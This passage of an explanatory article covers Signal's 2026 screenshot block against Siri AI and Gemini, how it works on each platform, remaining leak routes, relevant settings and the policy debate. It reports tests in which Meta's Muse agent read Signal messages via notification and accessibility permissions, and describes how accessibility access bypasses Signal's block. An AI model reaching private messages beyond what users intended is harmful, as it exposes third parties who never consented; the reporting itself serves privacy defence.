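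Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the system works as Apple describes, Google shouldn't have any readable data to hand over. But a government could instead demand physical access to the machines, which would make the TEE.fail results relevant again.

Whittaker writes that confidential computing still leaves the providers with the power to decide how much privacy people get. Her objection holds even if nobody breaks the hardware, because Apple can publish new server software, send more kinds of request to the cloud or decide that a future feature needs to keep more data. Researchers might notice such a change, but Signal couldn't prevent it.

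When EFF wrote its guide, Google kept chats for 72 hours if the user had turned the history off. EFF pointed out that Google's restraint in using those chats was a matter of policy, with no technical limit behind it. In November 2026, four days before Signal's announcement, Google changed the retention period on its privacy page from 72 hours to around two months. The change didn't require breaking any encryption, and it applied even to people who had chosen the most private permanent setting.

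Training raises a separate problem because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, which another user may later extract. Knodel and Fábrega argue that training a shared AI model on end-to-end encrypted messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, however securely the company does it. With Keep Activity on, a Signal chat that Ben shares with Gemini can become training data. Google's new control will let him refuse, but Ana has to rely on him to do so.

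On this evidence, Signal's objection is much stronger against Gemini's default settings than against Apple's Private Cloud Compute, because Google keeps readable copies, as it acknowledges. The remaining dispute over Apple is how far to trust a careful design that the company can change. Reasonable people will disagree about that, depending on who they think might want their messages.

For people who don't want to make that judgement, EFF proposes an "on-device only" mode that would stop the assistant from sending anything to a server. Samsung already offers one for its own AI features. The assistant would be less capable in this mode, because the largest models don't fit on a phone, but Ben could ask about Ana's message without wondering which company's servers had received it.

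## What did Signal change in November 2026, and how does the block work?

In November 2026, Signal tried to prevent assistants from capturing chats, because it can't control what Apple or Google does with a chat after an assistant captures it. The change came in ordinary app updates, and users need version 8.35.1 or later on Android or 8.37 or later on iPhone, as Rudra reports in *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* (2026). Signal develops its apps in public, and the code change that added the iPhone setting dates from 2 November, eighteen days before the announcement. The code change is among the sources listed in *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*.

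In the announcement, Whittaker contrasts the assistants with Signal's open-source code and formally verified encryption protocol, which outsiders can inspect. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program does what it should. *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats* adds that Google DeepMind's AI had helped formally verify Signal's encryption code earlier that month. Such a proof doesn't cover what happens to a message once Ben's phone displays it.

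Signal's block differs by platform. On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal blocks screenshots by default. On Android, screenshots work normally until Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen, so someone who never opens an assistant over Signal may not notice any change. Macs have no block. Headlines tended to simplify this, as in Shanklin's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* (2026) in Engadget and Smalley's *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (2026) in The Record. Smalley wrote that Signal would by default stop people on Google's or Apple's operating systems from taking screenshots, but mentioned the detection further down.

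### Block Siri AI

On iOS 27, the new setting is called Block Siri AI, and Signal turns it on for everyone. It blocks screenshots and screen recordings inside the app, according to Rudra. It also hides chats in the App Switcher, which Signal's older iPhone option already did.

The setting's name is a little misleading because it gives Signal's reason for the setting, not its most obvious effect. While the setting is on, users can't take screenshots of chats, even if they have never used Siri.

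Pogorelec (2026) tested the block in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*. The screenshot showed the Signal logo in the middle of a white background, with no messages. Pogorelec doesn't name the phone, but it was probably an iPhone, since Android normally prevents the screenshot altogether.

Signal also explains why the screenshot failed. Suppose Ana sends Ben a map of the hospital car park, and he takes a screenshot to keep a copy. He gets the logo instead, and Signal then shows him a message with several choices, including turning the block off completely or for ten minutes. *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default to Keep Siri AI Out* (Levytam, 2026) also describes the ten-minute option as a pause. If Ben chooses it, he can take his screenshot without needing to remember to turn the protection back on.

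The pause applies to Siri as well as to Ben, because Signal can't allow one and refuse the other. If he asks Siri a question during those ten minutes with the chat open, Signal won't stop Siri from reading it. Ten minutes is a sensible compromise because it's long enough to capture a long conversation in several screenshots and short enough that most people won't ask Siri anything in the meantime.

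### How an iPhone app can block a screenshot

Apple gives developers no public way to switch off screen capture, as a developer notes in the Apple developer forum thread *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*. Apple does give them two ways to detect it, which work very differently.

The first is for screen recording and for mirroring, which shows the phone's display on another screen. iOS notifies the app while either is in progress, so the app can cover its contents until it stops. According to a reply in the forum thread, this is the intended use of the feature.

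The second is for screenshots, and iOS tells the app about a screenshot only after taking it, when the picture is already in the user's photo library. An app that responds by covering its contents can therefore protect them from the next screenshot but not from the one just taken. The reply recommends using the notice to record screenshots, not to prevent them.

To block a screenshot, an app therefore has to hide its contents before anyone tries to take one. Developers can do this with the box that iOS provides for typing passwords. iOS leaves the contents of that box out of screenshots and recordings, even if a developer has put something else in it, such as a whole chat. The user still sees the chat on the display as usual. Several open-source libraries package this trick, and some widely used apps rely on it. Developers still worry about whether Apple will accept it, because Apple built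 the box for passwords and its rules allow apps to use only public features.

Signal probably uses this trick or something close to it. Pogorelec's screenshot fits this explanation, because it shows a logo on a white background, as it would if iOS removed the chat and left whatever Signal had placed behind it. The late notice would also still let Signal show Ben its message, since Signal only has to explain the screenshot after he has taken it.

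If Signal depends on a side effect of the password box, the block is less secure than it looks, because Apple could change that behaviour in any update, perhaps without meaning to affect Signal. Apple could also reject the method when it reviews a new version of the app. Neither has happened, and Apple approved version 8.37, which has a setting that names Apple's assistant.

#### Does it stop Siri?

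Pogorelec's test shows that an ordinary screenshot contains no messages. It doesn't directly show that Siri AI can't read them, because Siri might get its copy of the screen by another path inside iOS.

There is still good reason to expect the block to work. Apple says that when an app has no annotations, Siri reads only its pixels. If iOS gives Siri the same picture as the screenshot tool, Siri gets only the logo. Signal also probably tested the setting on Siri AI before naming it after Siri AI, but Whittaker reports no such test. Anyone with a suitable iPhone can run a simple test by opening a Signal chat and saying "Summarize this", first with the setting on and then with it off.

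### Who gets the iPhone block

Signal limits the block to iOS 27 because Siri AI arrived with that version. iOS 26 doesn't have Onscreen Awareness, so blocking screenshots there would inconvenience users without protecting them from that feature.

The same argument applies to iPhones that have iOS 27 but not Siri AI, such as the standard iPhone 15 and every iPhone in the European Union. Rudra says the setting is on by default on any iPhone with iOS 27 and the right version of Signal, and mentions no exception for these phones. If Signal checks only the iOS version, their owners have lost easy screenshots because of an assistant their phones don't have.

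Signal made a similar choice on Windows 11, where it blocks screenshots even on computers that can't run Recall. The choice is easier to defend on iPhones. If Signal checked each phone's model and region, it would have to update its list whenever Apple extended Siri AI, and a mistake would leave people exposed without their knowledge. People whose iPhones lack Siri AI can also turn the setting off without giving Siri AI access to anything, though they lose the protection against screen recording. Signal could make that decision easier by telling people when their iPhones don't have Siri AI.

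### What happens on an Android phone

Android already had a suitable setting, Screen security, which people could turn on to hide their chats. Signal's new code turns it on for them when an assistant asks to read the screen. Part of that code is a file named AssistantScreenSecurityObserver, one of the sources for *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. Together with Android's own documentation, that article's account of the code gives this sequence:

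1. Ben has his chat with Ana open and summons Gemini, which asks Android for the contents of the screen.
2. Android gives the open app a chance to add details for the assistant. This tells Signal that an assistant has made a request.
3. Signal turns on Screen security.
4. A prompt tells Ben about the change and offers to undo it.
5. If he does nothing, Screen security stays on, and he can't take screenshots in Signal until he turns it off himself.
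6. The prompt doesn't appear again for 90 days.

Signal can detect an assistant's request for the screen but not the reason for it. If Gemini requests the screen every time it opens, Ben could see Signal's prompt after asking for a weather forecast. The prompt would correctly show that Gemini had requested his screen for a question that didn't need it, though he might think it was a mistake. Google's help pages leave unclear whether Gemini makes such requests.

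#### The secure-window flag

Screen security sets an Android flag called FLAG_SECURE on Signal's windows. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* recommends the flag for apps such as password managers and banking apps. Android still shows a flagged window on the phone's own display, but it blocks screenshots of the window and keeps it off non-secure displays, such as a television that the user is casting to. Users therefore have to turn Screen security off before they can show a Signal chat on a larger screen.

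That page covers only images, but the flag also withholds the screen text, because an assistant receives just an empty outline of a flagged window. The flag therefore blocks both ways of reading the screen through the assistant interface.

Android's flag is also a better tool than the one on iPhones because Android documents it and intends it for this purpose, so Signal doesn't have to worry that an update will quietly break it.

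#### Does the first request get through?

Signal turns on the flag in response to an assistant's request for the screen, so the flag may come on too late to stop that request. Rudra writes that Screen security comes on the first time an assistant tries to read Signal's screen, but doesn't say whether that first attempt fails.

Whether the assistant gets Ana's message depends on timing within a fraction of a second. If Android runs Signal's code before it collects the text, Signal can set the flag in time, and the assistant gets the empty outline. If Android collects the text first, the assistant gets the message, and Signal blocks only later requests. Android handles the screenshot separately and may take it while Signal is still reacting, so Gemini could in principle receive the picture without the text.

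A user can test whether the first request gets through by turning off Screen security on a phone that has never shown the prompt, opening a chat and asking Gemini what the screen says. The request got through if Gemini quotes the chat and Signal's prompt appears a moment later. The result might differ between phones.

A single captured screen could still matter a lot. If Ben asks Gemini about the one message in which Ana mentions her clinic, blocking later requests doesn't help her. He can avoid this by turning on Screen security himself before he first uses an assistant over Signal. This gives him the same protection as the automatic block, which uses the same setting.

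#### The 90-day gap

The 90-day limit is meant to keep people who like taking screenshots and often use Gemini from seeing the same prompt several times a day.

It's less clear what Signal does about new requests during those 90 days if Ben has turned Screen security off again. It probably leaves the setting off, because turning it back on without telling him would make his screenshots fail for no visible reason, which Signal was trying to avoid. If it does leave the setting off, and Ben turned it off on 1 December to take one screenshot, an assistant can read any chat he has open until 1 March unless he turns it back on.

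The iPhone version handles this better because Ben can pause it for ten minutes to save one picture, without having to decide about the next three months. A similar pause on Android would probably help Signal's users more than a shorter gap between prompts.

### Why Signal didn't block every Android screenshot

Signal could have turned on Screen security for all its Android users, as it did on Windows 11. That would have settled the question about the first request and covered phones where Signal can't detect an assistant. Rudra notes that such phones exist but doesn't list them.

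Signal's reason for not doing so is that it couldn't always explain to users why a screenshot failed. On phones from many makers, Signal can't reliably detect screenshot attempts once screenshots are off. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* mentions Google's own Pixel phones as the exception. On the others, Ben would press the buttons and get no picture, and Signal couldn't show him the helpful message that an iPhone user gets.

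Since version 14, Android has had an official way to tell an app about screenshots, but it doesn't work for a window with the secure flag, according to Android Developers' *ScreenCaptureCallback*. An app therefore can't use this feature to detect screenshots of a window where it blocks them. iOS has no official way to block a screenshot, but it tells the app after one is taken, which is early enough for the app to show an explanation.

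Blocking screenshots confuses some users, which is a real drawback for Signal. Its help page already has an entry titled "Why can't I take a screenshot on Microsoft Windows?", which suggests that the Windows block puzzled people. The confusion is likely to be worse on phones, where people often take screenshots to save an address or a joke, or to keep evidence of abuse. Some of them would decide that Signal was broken and move to a messenger with weaker protection.

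But confusion can't fully explain the decision, because Signal could have shown people a notice about the change when they first opened the new version. Some would have forgotten it by the time a screenshot failed, but it would have helped many others. Signal could also have used the iPhone approach on Pixels, where it can apparently detect screenshot attempts, though its Android app would then have behaved differently depending on who made the phone.

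The one clear advantage of detection over a universal block is that it doesn't affect people if no assistant ever requests their chats, including people who have turned Gemini off. On iOS 27, everyone loses screenshots in Signal whether or not they use Siri AI, while on Android the loss falls mostly on people who use an assistant. But detection gives weaker protection to the people who write to those users, at least before the first detection and on phones where detection fails. For a messenger whose main promise is privacy, detection is the more questionable design, though Signal had no good alternative because of Android's missing notice.

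### Why the Mac has no block

Signal's Mac app does nothing to stop Siri AI. Whittaker says this is because there is no way to restrict access "without making drastic compromises to the core user experience". *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* reports a more technical reason, which is that Signal has found no macOS interface that reliably blocks screenshots. According to the same article, macOS protects only against continuous screen recording, while most agents read apps by taking single screenshots.

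Both reasons can be true. A question on Apple's developer forum, *Technical guidance request*, shows how the existing protection works in practice. The developer wants to stop people from recording an app's contents on a Mac but still let them show the app on a television through AirPlay, Apple's wireless display system. macOS often treats the two alike, so the television shows a grey or blank area instead of the contents. The developer asks whether a window property called sharingType, which controls whether other software can read the window, is the right tool, and whether macOS offers an official way to distinguish mirroring from recording.

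If Signal adopted this kind of protection, Ben's chats might go blank whenever he connected his Mac to a television or projector, yet an assistant that takes single screenshots could still read them. The protection would not be worth that inconvenience, and Signal was right not to offer it under a name like Block Siri AI, because people would have trusted it.

The iPhone trick is also hard to use in Signal Desktop, which is built with Electron, because it depends on a password box from Apple's toolkit for iPhone and iPad apps.

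The gap is most awkward in the European Union, where Apple offers Siri AI on Macs but not on iPhones. If Signal turns on the block based only on the iOS version, its users there have it on their iPhones, which lack Siri AI, but not on their Macs. For now, Signal's Mac users have to rely on Excluded Apps, a setting that Apple controls and each user has to find.

### The blocks by platform

This table includes the older block on Windows 11 for comparison.

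| Platform | What triggers the block | Default | What it blocks | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone with iOS 27 | Nothing; it applies from the start | On | Screenshots and screen recordings in Signal, and the view of chats in the App Switcher | Turn off Block Siri AI in Signal's privacy settings, or pause it for ten minutes |
| Android | An assistant's request to read the screen, if Signal can detect it | Off until Signal detects a request | Screenshots, the screen text that Android gives to assistants, and casting to displays that aren't secure | Use the prompt, or turn off Screen security in Signal's privacy settings |
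| Windows 11 | Nothing; it applies from the start | On | Screenshots of Signal's window, including those that Recall takes | Turn off Screen security in Signal's privacy settings and confirm the warning |
| macOS | Signal has no block | None | Nothing | Nothing to undo |

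## What can still reach a Signal message, and which settings help?

Signal's block protects the chat on the screen. A message can still leave Signal in a notification or a saved file, through an agent with special permissions, or on someone else's phone. Whittaker calls the remedy "incomplete". Settings can narrow most of these gaps, but they are spread over several menus, and almost every one has a drawback for the user.

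### Notifications

Notifications appear outside Signal's window, so blocking screenshots of that window doesn't hide them. The AI news site Bot Mutiny warns in *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) that screenshot blocks aren't a confirmed fix for notification access.

The most thorough remedy is to remove names and message text from Signal's notifications. Activist Checklist, a site with security guides for activists, recommends tapping the avatar in Signal, opening Settings > Notifications > Notification Content and choosing "No Name or Content". Ben's notifications then show only that he has a new message. This works against any program that reads notifications, including any he installs later. But he has to open Signal to find out whether a message is urgent, and no assistant can read Ana's messages to him from the notifications while he drives.

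Hiding message text in notifications also protects disappearing messages. In April 2026, Techlore's *Your Deleted Signal Messages Were Never Really Gone* reported that iPhones had kept notification text after the messages had expired or been deleted. Forensic tools used by police could extract it. Apple has since fixed the bug, but a phone can't keep text that Signal never put in a notification.

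An Android user who wants to keep seeing message text in notifications can instead limit which apps read it. Google says the control is in the phone's settings under Apps > Special app access > Notification read, reply & control > Google. On some phones the last steps are More > Special access > Notification access. Turning off access there stops Gemini from reading and answering messages in notifications. The same menu shows whether any other agent has this access.

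Disconnecting Device Assistance also stops Gemini from reading notifications, but it disables timers and other basic functions. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, EFF suspects most people have Device Assistance on for those functions. Removing only the notification permission is usually the better choice, because Google says the feature can work without its optional permissions.

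### Files outside Signal

Signal can't protect a photo Ben has saved from a chat, a document he has downloaded, or a screenshot he took while the block was off.

No single setting solves this problem. Apple's Excluded Apps list works by app, so excluding Signal doesn't cover a photo that is now in the Photos app. Ben might be able to exclude Photos too, since the list accepts at least one of Apple's own apps, Messages. But he would then no longer be able to ask Siri for a picture by describing it, one of Siri's more useful functions.

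The better remedy is to leave attachments in Signal and delete copies that are no longer needed. Ben then gives up the convenience of having the photo in his gallery, and he loses the photo if Ana's message disappears. Deleted copies may also remain in a "recently deleted" album or a cloud backup for a while.

### Apple's Excluded Apps

When iOS 27 came out in September, people who wanted to keep Siri AI away from an app had to change several settings for that app. One of them, Show Content in Search, controlled whether the app's content appeared in the phone's search. To stop Onscreen Awareness as well, they had to turn off Siri AI altogether.

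EFF had campaigned for a simpler control. It wanted users to be able to keep the operating system's AI out of an app, even at the cost of some features, as Klosowski (2026) recounts in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. Apple added one in October, with iOS 27.2. Kasiya (2026), in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, gives the steps:

1. Open Settings and tap Siri.
2. Tap Excluded Apps, then Add Apps.
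3. Select the apps that Siri should not access.
4. Tap the checkmark in the top-right corner.

To undo this, the user taps Edit on the same page, then the red circle beside the app, Delete and the checkmark.

The list controls what Siri, Search and suggestions can access. If Ben adds Signal, he can no longer open Siri over a chat and ask about Ana's message. Excluding an app may also stop other features from working. Someone who excludes Messages can't have Siri AI read or answer texts, and Kasiya warns that excluding Mail or WhatsApp may prevent Siri from drafting emails or sending messages in those apps.

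EFF regards these losses as a sign that the setting works. They are reasonable evidence, because an assistant with access to the chat could normally answer, but they aren't conclusive, because Siri could refuse to answer even if iOS had already copied the screen. If the exclusion works as described, it also keeps Signal's content out of requests that Siri sends to Apple's servers.

Apple's release notes don't explain what Siri can still do with an excluded app. In early November, Apple's support pages also didn't say whether people without Siri AI could see the setting.

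Block Siri AI and Excluded Apps have similar purposes but work separately, so an iPhone user can have both on.

| | Block Siri AI | Excluded Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides it | Signal | Apple |
| Where it is on an iPhone | Signal's privacy settings | Settings > Siri |
| System it needs | iOS 27 | iOS 27.2 |
| Before the user does anything | On | The user has to add Signal |
| What it restricts | Any screenshot or recording of Signal | Siri's, Search's and suggestions' access to Signal |
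| The user's own screenshots | Blocked | Still possible |

Excluded Apps is more precise because it restricts the assistant without restricting the user, but Ben has to know about it. Block Siri AI protects Ana's messages even if Ben has never opened the Siri settings, and it is a backup if Apple's exclusion fails. Using both makes sense for people who don't mind losing screenshots.

### Macs

On a Mac, where Signal has no block of its own, Ben can add Signal to Excluded Apps in System Settings. This has the same drawback as on an iPhone, and he has to do it separately on each device unless Apple syncs the list.

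Excluded Apps restricts Siri but not other programs that can capture the screen, so Ben should also check his Mac's privacy settings and remove screen recording or accessibility access from any agent that doesn't need it. The agent then won't be able to do tasks that depend on seeing or operating other apps.

He could also unlink Signal from the Mac and read his messages only on his phone. That is the surest way to keep new messages off the Mac, but people who type long messages or use Signal at work would find it a nuisance. It makes most sense for someone who rarely uses Signal on the computer.

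### Android phones and Gemini's switches

On some Android phones, Signal can't detect when an assistant requests the screen. Owners may have trouble telling whether their phone is affected, because if Signal's prompt never appears, either no assistant has made a request or Signal didn't detect it.

Users can fix this by turning on Screen security by hand. According to Signal's *Screen Security*, the option is under Privacy, which users reach by tapping their profile in the app. The setting then stays on whether or not Signal detects an assistant, but as usual it blocks screenshots and casting to a television.

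Gemini has its own switches, and several restrict different things:

| What to change | Where to find it | What it stops | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen context | Gemini app > profile picture > Settings > Screen context | Gemini deciding for itself to read the screen | Questions about the screen without tapping "Ask about…" |
| Device Assistance | Gemini app > profile picture > Settings > Personal Intelligence > Connected Apps | Gemini reading notifications and controlling the phone | Timers and other basic commands |
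| Screen automation | Gemini app > menu > profile picture > Settings > Screen automation > Do not allow | Gemini operating other apps through their screens | Orders and bookings in apps that have no direct connection |
| "Hey Google" | Gemini app > menu > profile picture > Settings > Talk to Gemini hands-free | Opening Gemini by voice | Hands-free use |
| Power button | Phone settings > System > Gestures > Press and hold power button | Opening Gemini with that button | A quick way to reach the assistant |

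Sources describe the menu differently. Google lists two options under Screen context, "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot". *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* described the same two at the end of November. Both need to be off. EFF's October instructions put Screen context under Device controls and name a single option, "Use screen and app data". Google may have rearranged the menu or may show different versions to different people. Someone who can't find one version can look for the other.

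None of these options turns off screen context for one app alone. Ben can't use Gemini's settings to let it read recipes but block it from his chats with Ana. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises "granular" control, meaning that users can disable whole AI features or particular components of them. For screen context, those components are text and screenshots, not individual apps.

Signal's Screen security setting is the closest thing he has to a per-app switch. It stops Gemini from reading his Signal chats, even if he taps "Ask about…", but still lets it read recipes. It also stops him from taking screenshots of Signal, which iPhone users can avoid by relying on Excluded Apps instead.

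Gemini lets users disconnect Connected Apps one at a time, but Signal isn't one of them. A user who doesn't see Signal on the list could wrongly conclude that Gemini can't read Signal messages.

The last two rows of the table matter to people who open Gemini by accident. Google says that anyone who has stopped Gemini from starting by voice or touch must unlock the phone and open the Gemini app to use it. The app then fills the screen in place of the Signal chat, so the user is much less likely to share the chat unintentionally. Having to open the app is a minor inconvenience for someone who uses Gemini only occasionally.

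### People who turn the block off

Signal lets users turn off its screenshot block, but Whittaker warns that this may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own and "break our privacy guarantees". Users are most likely to turn it off for a harmless reason, to take a screenshot.

On an iPhone, the ten-minute pause is the best option for an occasional screenshot. People who take screenshots every day can add Signal to Excluded Apps and leave Block Siri AI off. Siri should still be unable to read the chat, but other screenshot and recording functions will work again. Each screenshot is saved in the Photos app, where Siri may be able to find it.

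Android has no such compromise. If Ben turns Screen security off there, he can reduce the risk by also turning off screen context, but that affects Gemini in every app. He also has to avoid tapping "Ask about…" over a Signal chat. Someone who takes few screenshots is better off leaving Screen security on and turning it off only when needed, provided they remember to turn it back on.

### Agents from other companies

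Apple's and Google's switches control their own assistants but not an agent such as Meta's Muse, which can order groceries online or phone customer service for its user (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people downloaded Muse in about two months after its September launch (Paul, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Reuters, 2026).

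Reuters' tests of the AI agent Muse provide the clearest evidence so far that an agent has read Signal messages. Reuters investigated after Meta employees complained internally about Muse's behaviour, and Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, helped with the tests. On Android, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages from notifications, without needing a connection to Signal through Meta's Connector tool. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

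*Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) also reports that on the Mac, the agent used permissions the user had granted. Apple said it had since restricted the accessibility route in a system update and introduced permissions for agents, so the Mac result may no longer hold. Old permissions are still worth checking. A related Bot Mutiny report notes that Apple's tests of more specific Mac permissions leave in place any access the user has already approved.

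Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That is consistent with the tests, because a person who lets Muse read notifications during setup has granted a permission, but may have been thinking of delivery updates rather than private messages. Meta's own employees hadn't expected some of these uses.

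Some other allegations are much less certain. Constantin (2026), in *'An extreme privacy violation'*, reports that internal posts also describe Muse posting bank balances, but Reuters couldn't establish whether those balances belonged to real people or Muse had invented them. The tests with Signal messages are stronger evidence because the agent retrieved text that was actually on the device.

#### What accessibility access allows

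An accessibility service on Android can read other apps, press their buttons, enter text, and detect when the text in a window changes. An AI agent with this access could read an open chat without a screenshot, and could potentially open other chats. It can keep receiving text for as long as the permission is on.

Signal's block therefore offers little protection against agents with accessibility permission. Screen readers have to keep working while Screen security is on, and an agent with the same permission can receive the same text. Reading text this way also bypasses the request that Signal watches for on Android. Whittaker writes that there is "a growing need for tools" to keep agents like Muse out, which suggests she doesn't consider the new block sufficient.

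Android users have to turn on an app's accessibility access themselves in the phone's settings, where Android warns that the app can view the screen and perform actions. Since Android 13, the system has also made this permission harder to grant for many apps installed from outside an app store. Neither measure helps much if a well-known company's app asks for the permission during setup and the user agrees.

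A third measure is more promising. Since Android 14, developers have been able to mark parts of an app as sensitive, so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read them. In principle, a messenger could use this to block general-purpose agents without blocking screen readers. This works only if agents don't declare themselves as accessibility tools, so someone has to check those declarations. A mistake could also lock out a less common tool that a disabled person relies on.

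For now, the best defence is to refuse or remove the agent's permissions. Android lists accessibility services in the Accessibility settings and apps with notification access in the separate menu described earlier, so Ben has to check both. Without these permissions, an agent can still do tasks through services he connects to it directly, but it can't work in most other apps. Someone who uses a screen reader should take care not to turn it off by mistake.

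### The other phones in a chat

Ana's settings don't affect anyone else's device, so in a group she depends on every other member. Even one member who uses a Mac, has an Android phone on which detection fails, or has turned the block off can expose the conversation.

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose a group has ten members, and each independently has a 10% chance of having an exposed device, meaning one on which an assistant could read the chat. Nobody has measured the real figure. Each member then has a 90% chance of not being exposed, so the chance that all ten are safe is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

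0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

If each person in a group of ten independently has a 10% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one of them is exposed is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance is 19% for two people, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. Someone who reads Signal on both a phone and a computer may have a higher risk than someone who uses only a phone, because either device could be exposed.

The result also depends heavily on the risk per person. If better defaults reduced that risk from 10% to 1%, the risk for a group of ten would fall from 65% to just under 10%. Signal's decision to turn on the iPhone block by default for everyone matters because Ana can't change the settings on nine other people's phones.

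#### When the risks are connected

Members of a real group are unlikely to be independent. Colleagues may have identical work phones, and a group of activists may all follow the same security guide. Such similarities usually make the exposed devices cluster in certain groups, which lowers the chance that any particular group has at least one. The opposite can also happen. All four cases below have the same average risk of 10% per person:

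| How the ten members' risks are related | Chance that at least one is exposed |
|---|---|
| Each member's risk is independent | 65% |
| Half of all groups are careful, with a 2% risk per member, and half are careless, with 18% | 52% |
| All ten have the same setup, so either everyone is exposed or nobody is | 10% |
| Members take turns using an assistant for the group's notes, so exactly one is exposed at any time | 100% |

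In the second case, a careful group has an 18% chance of containing an exposed device and a careless one has an 86% chance. The average of 52% describes neither group well, so Ana would learn more by finding out which kind of group she is in. In the third case, exposure is much rarer, but when it happens, it affects all ten members' devices.

Even on an exposed device, an assistant may not have read anything. Siri AI or Gemini can normally read a chat only if the member opens the assistant while the chat is on the screen, but an agent that reads notifications may get a message as it arrives. An assistant is therefore less likely to capture a particular message than the group is to contain an exposed device, though the chance that it captures at least one message grows over months of conversation.

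Ana can ask the others to update Signal, leave its protection on and exclude it from Siri on their Macs. She can't check whether they have, and people forget or buy new phones. Disappearing messages shorten the time in which an assistant can find a message on the screen. She can also send very sensitive messages to one person instead of ten.

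## Who should decide what an assistant may read?

Ana can't change the settings on Ben's phone, and Signal has only crude tools for protecting her messages there. In the November announcement, Whittaker therefore asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for two things:

1. Developers should have an easy, well-documented way to opt an app out of AI data access and processing. It should cover screen reading, files, notifications, programming interfaces and other parts of the system, without undermining what the app is for.
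2. The companies should publish better documentation and technical specifications for their agents, particularly on how the agents access and process data.

The condition at the end of the first request is the hard part. Signal can already keep assistants from reading its screen on several platforms, but only by blocking its users' own screenshots too. It wants the operating system to distinguish an assistant's screen capture from a person's. It also wants the opt-out to cover notifications and files, which a screenshot block can't cover.

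The second request would burden the companies much less. Google could say in one sentence whether Gemini requests the screen every time it opens. Detailed specifications might help attackers a little, but Apple already accepts that risk when it lets researchers inspect its server software.

### A control for developers or for users

Signal first asked for a control that developers would set, but Smalley described the request as an easy way for users to opt out. Most of the disagreement is about whether developers or users should set that control.

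EFF asked Apple and Google for a per-app AI permission, so that people could block AI access to secure chat apps. MacRumors' *Apple Called Out in New 'Encrypt It Already' Campaign* (2026) reported in January that the request was part of a campaign that mainly pressed companies to deliver encryption they had promised. According to Klosowski, EFF wanted the setting to be "straightforward and easy to understand", even if people lost some features by using it.

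Apple's Excluded Apps list meets that request, but Google has no equivalent for Gemini's screen reading. According to a Chinese-language article, *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), EFF wants Google to let people turn off screen context and notification reading for individual apps.

EFF has also stated a stricter principle, that AI built into a device should never reach encrypted conversations without "opt-in user consent". Excluded Apps does not meet this principle, because Siri can read an app until the user adds it to the list. Under the principle, Siri could not read Signal unless Ben gave it permission. Apple has therefore granted what the campaign asked for but kept a default that violates EFF's principle.

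Signal and EFF are still allies. Whittaker thanks those pushing for similar changes and links to EFF's post about Excluded Apps. Klosowski welcomed Signal's block partly because people only have to update the app. But by "user", EFF means the person holding the phone, so if Ben opts in, EFF's principle is satisfied even though Ana has no say.

### What the companies have said

On the day of the announcement, Starks (2026) reported in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* that Apple, Google and Microsoft had not immediately responded. Three days later, Google and Microsoft declined to comment to Smalley, and Apple again did not immediately respond.

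Whittaker says she is "cautiously optimistic" because companies including Google and Apple are talking privately with Signal about how their systems should treat privacy-sensitive apps, and she hopes to have more to share soon. She doesn't mention Microsoft in that passage. On social media she was blunter, writing that operating system makers were integrating agents "recklessly", as Starks also reports.

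Only Signal has described these talks, and it gives no details, so they could be anything from joint engineering work to a few meetings. Apple added Excluded Apps about six weeks after Siri AI came out, so it can add a control for users quickly. A control for developers is a bigger concession, because it would let every company with an app in the App Store switch off part of Apple's main new feature.

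### The case for the app

A Signal chat contains the words of at least two people, and only one of them owns the phone that displays it. Whittaker writes that capture "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation". If only the phone's owner can object, everyone else in the chat depends on that owner, who may not know there is a decision to make.

The problem is clearest in group chats. In March, the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) began a letter campaign about the danger that AI agents pose to Signal groups such as ICE Watch, whose members follow US immigration enforcement. One member's agent could expose people who avoid AI. Fight for the Future weakens its case by claiming that most agents are designed to read and save everything on the screen. That is roughly true of Recall, but Apple and Google describe Siri AI and Gemini differently. Fight for the Future's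 *AI SNITCHES* argues more carefully that Recall threatens the protection of anyone whose messages its user receives, which doesn't depend on how most agents behave.

Defaults are the other reason to let the app decide. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in five changes a given setting, and that Ana and Ben decide independently. The chance that both phones are protected is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if protection is off by default and 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if it is on.

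One objection is that Ben can already forward Ana's messages to anyone he likes, so it seems odd to stop him from showing them to Siri. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) acknowledges that nobody can guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone.

But when Ben forwards a message, he chooses the message and who gets it. When he asks an assistant about something else, it may read whatever happens to be on the screen. An app's rule is good at preventing that kind of accident but does almost nothing to stop a recipient who means to share. This is a stronger argument for blocking assistants by default than for a ban that Ben can't lift.

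A more serious objection is that Signal isn't a typical developer, and others could misuse an opt-out that Apple builds for it. A shop could use it to block an assistant that compares prices, and a subscription service could hide its cancellation page from an agent whose user has asked it to cancel. Both could call this privacy protection, and Apple would find it hard to prove otherwise.

### The case for the user

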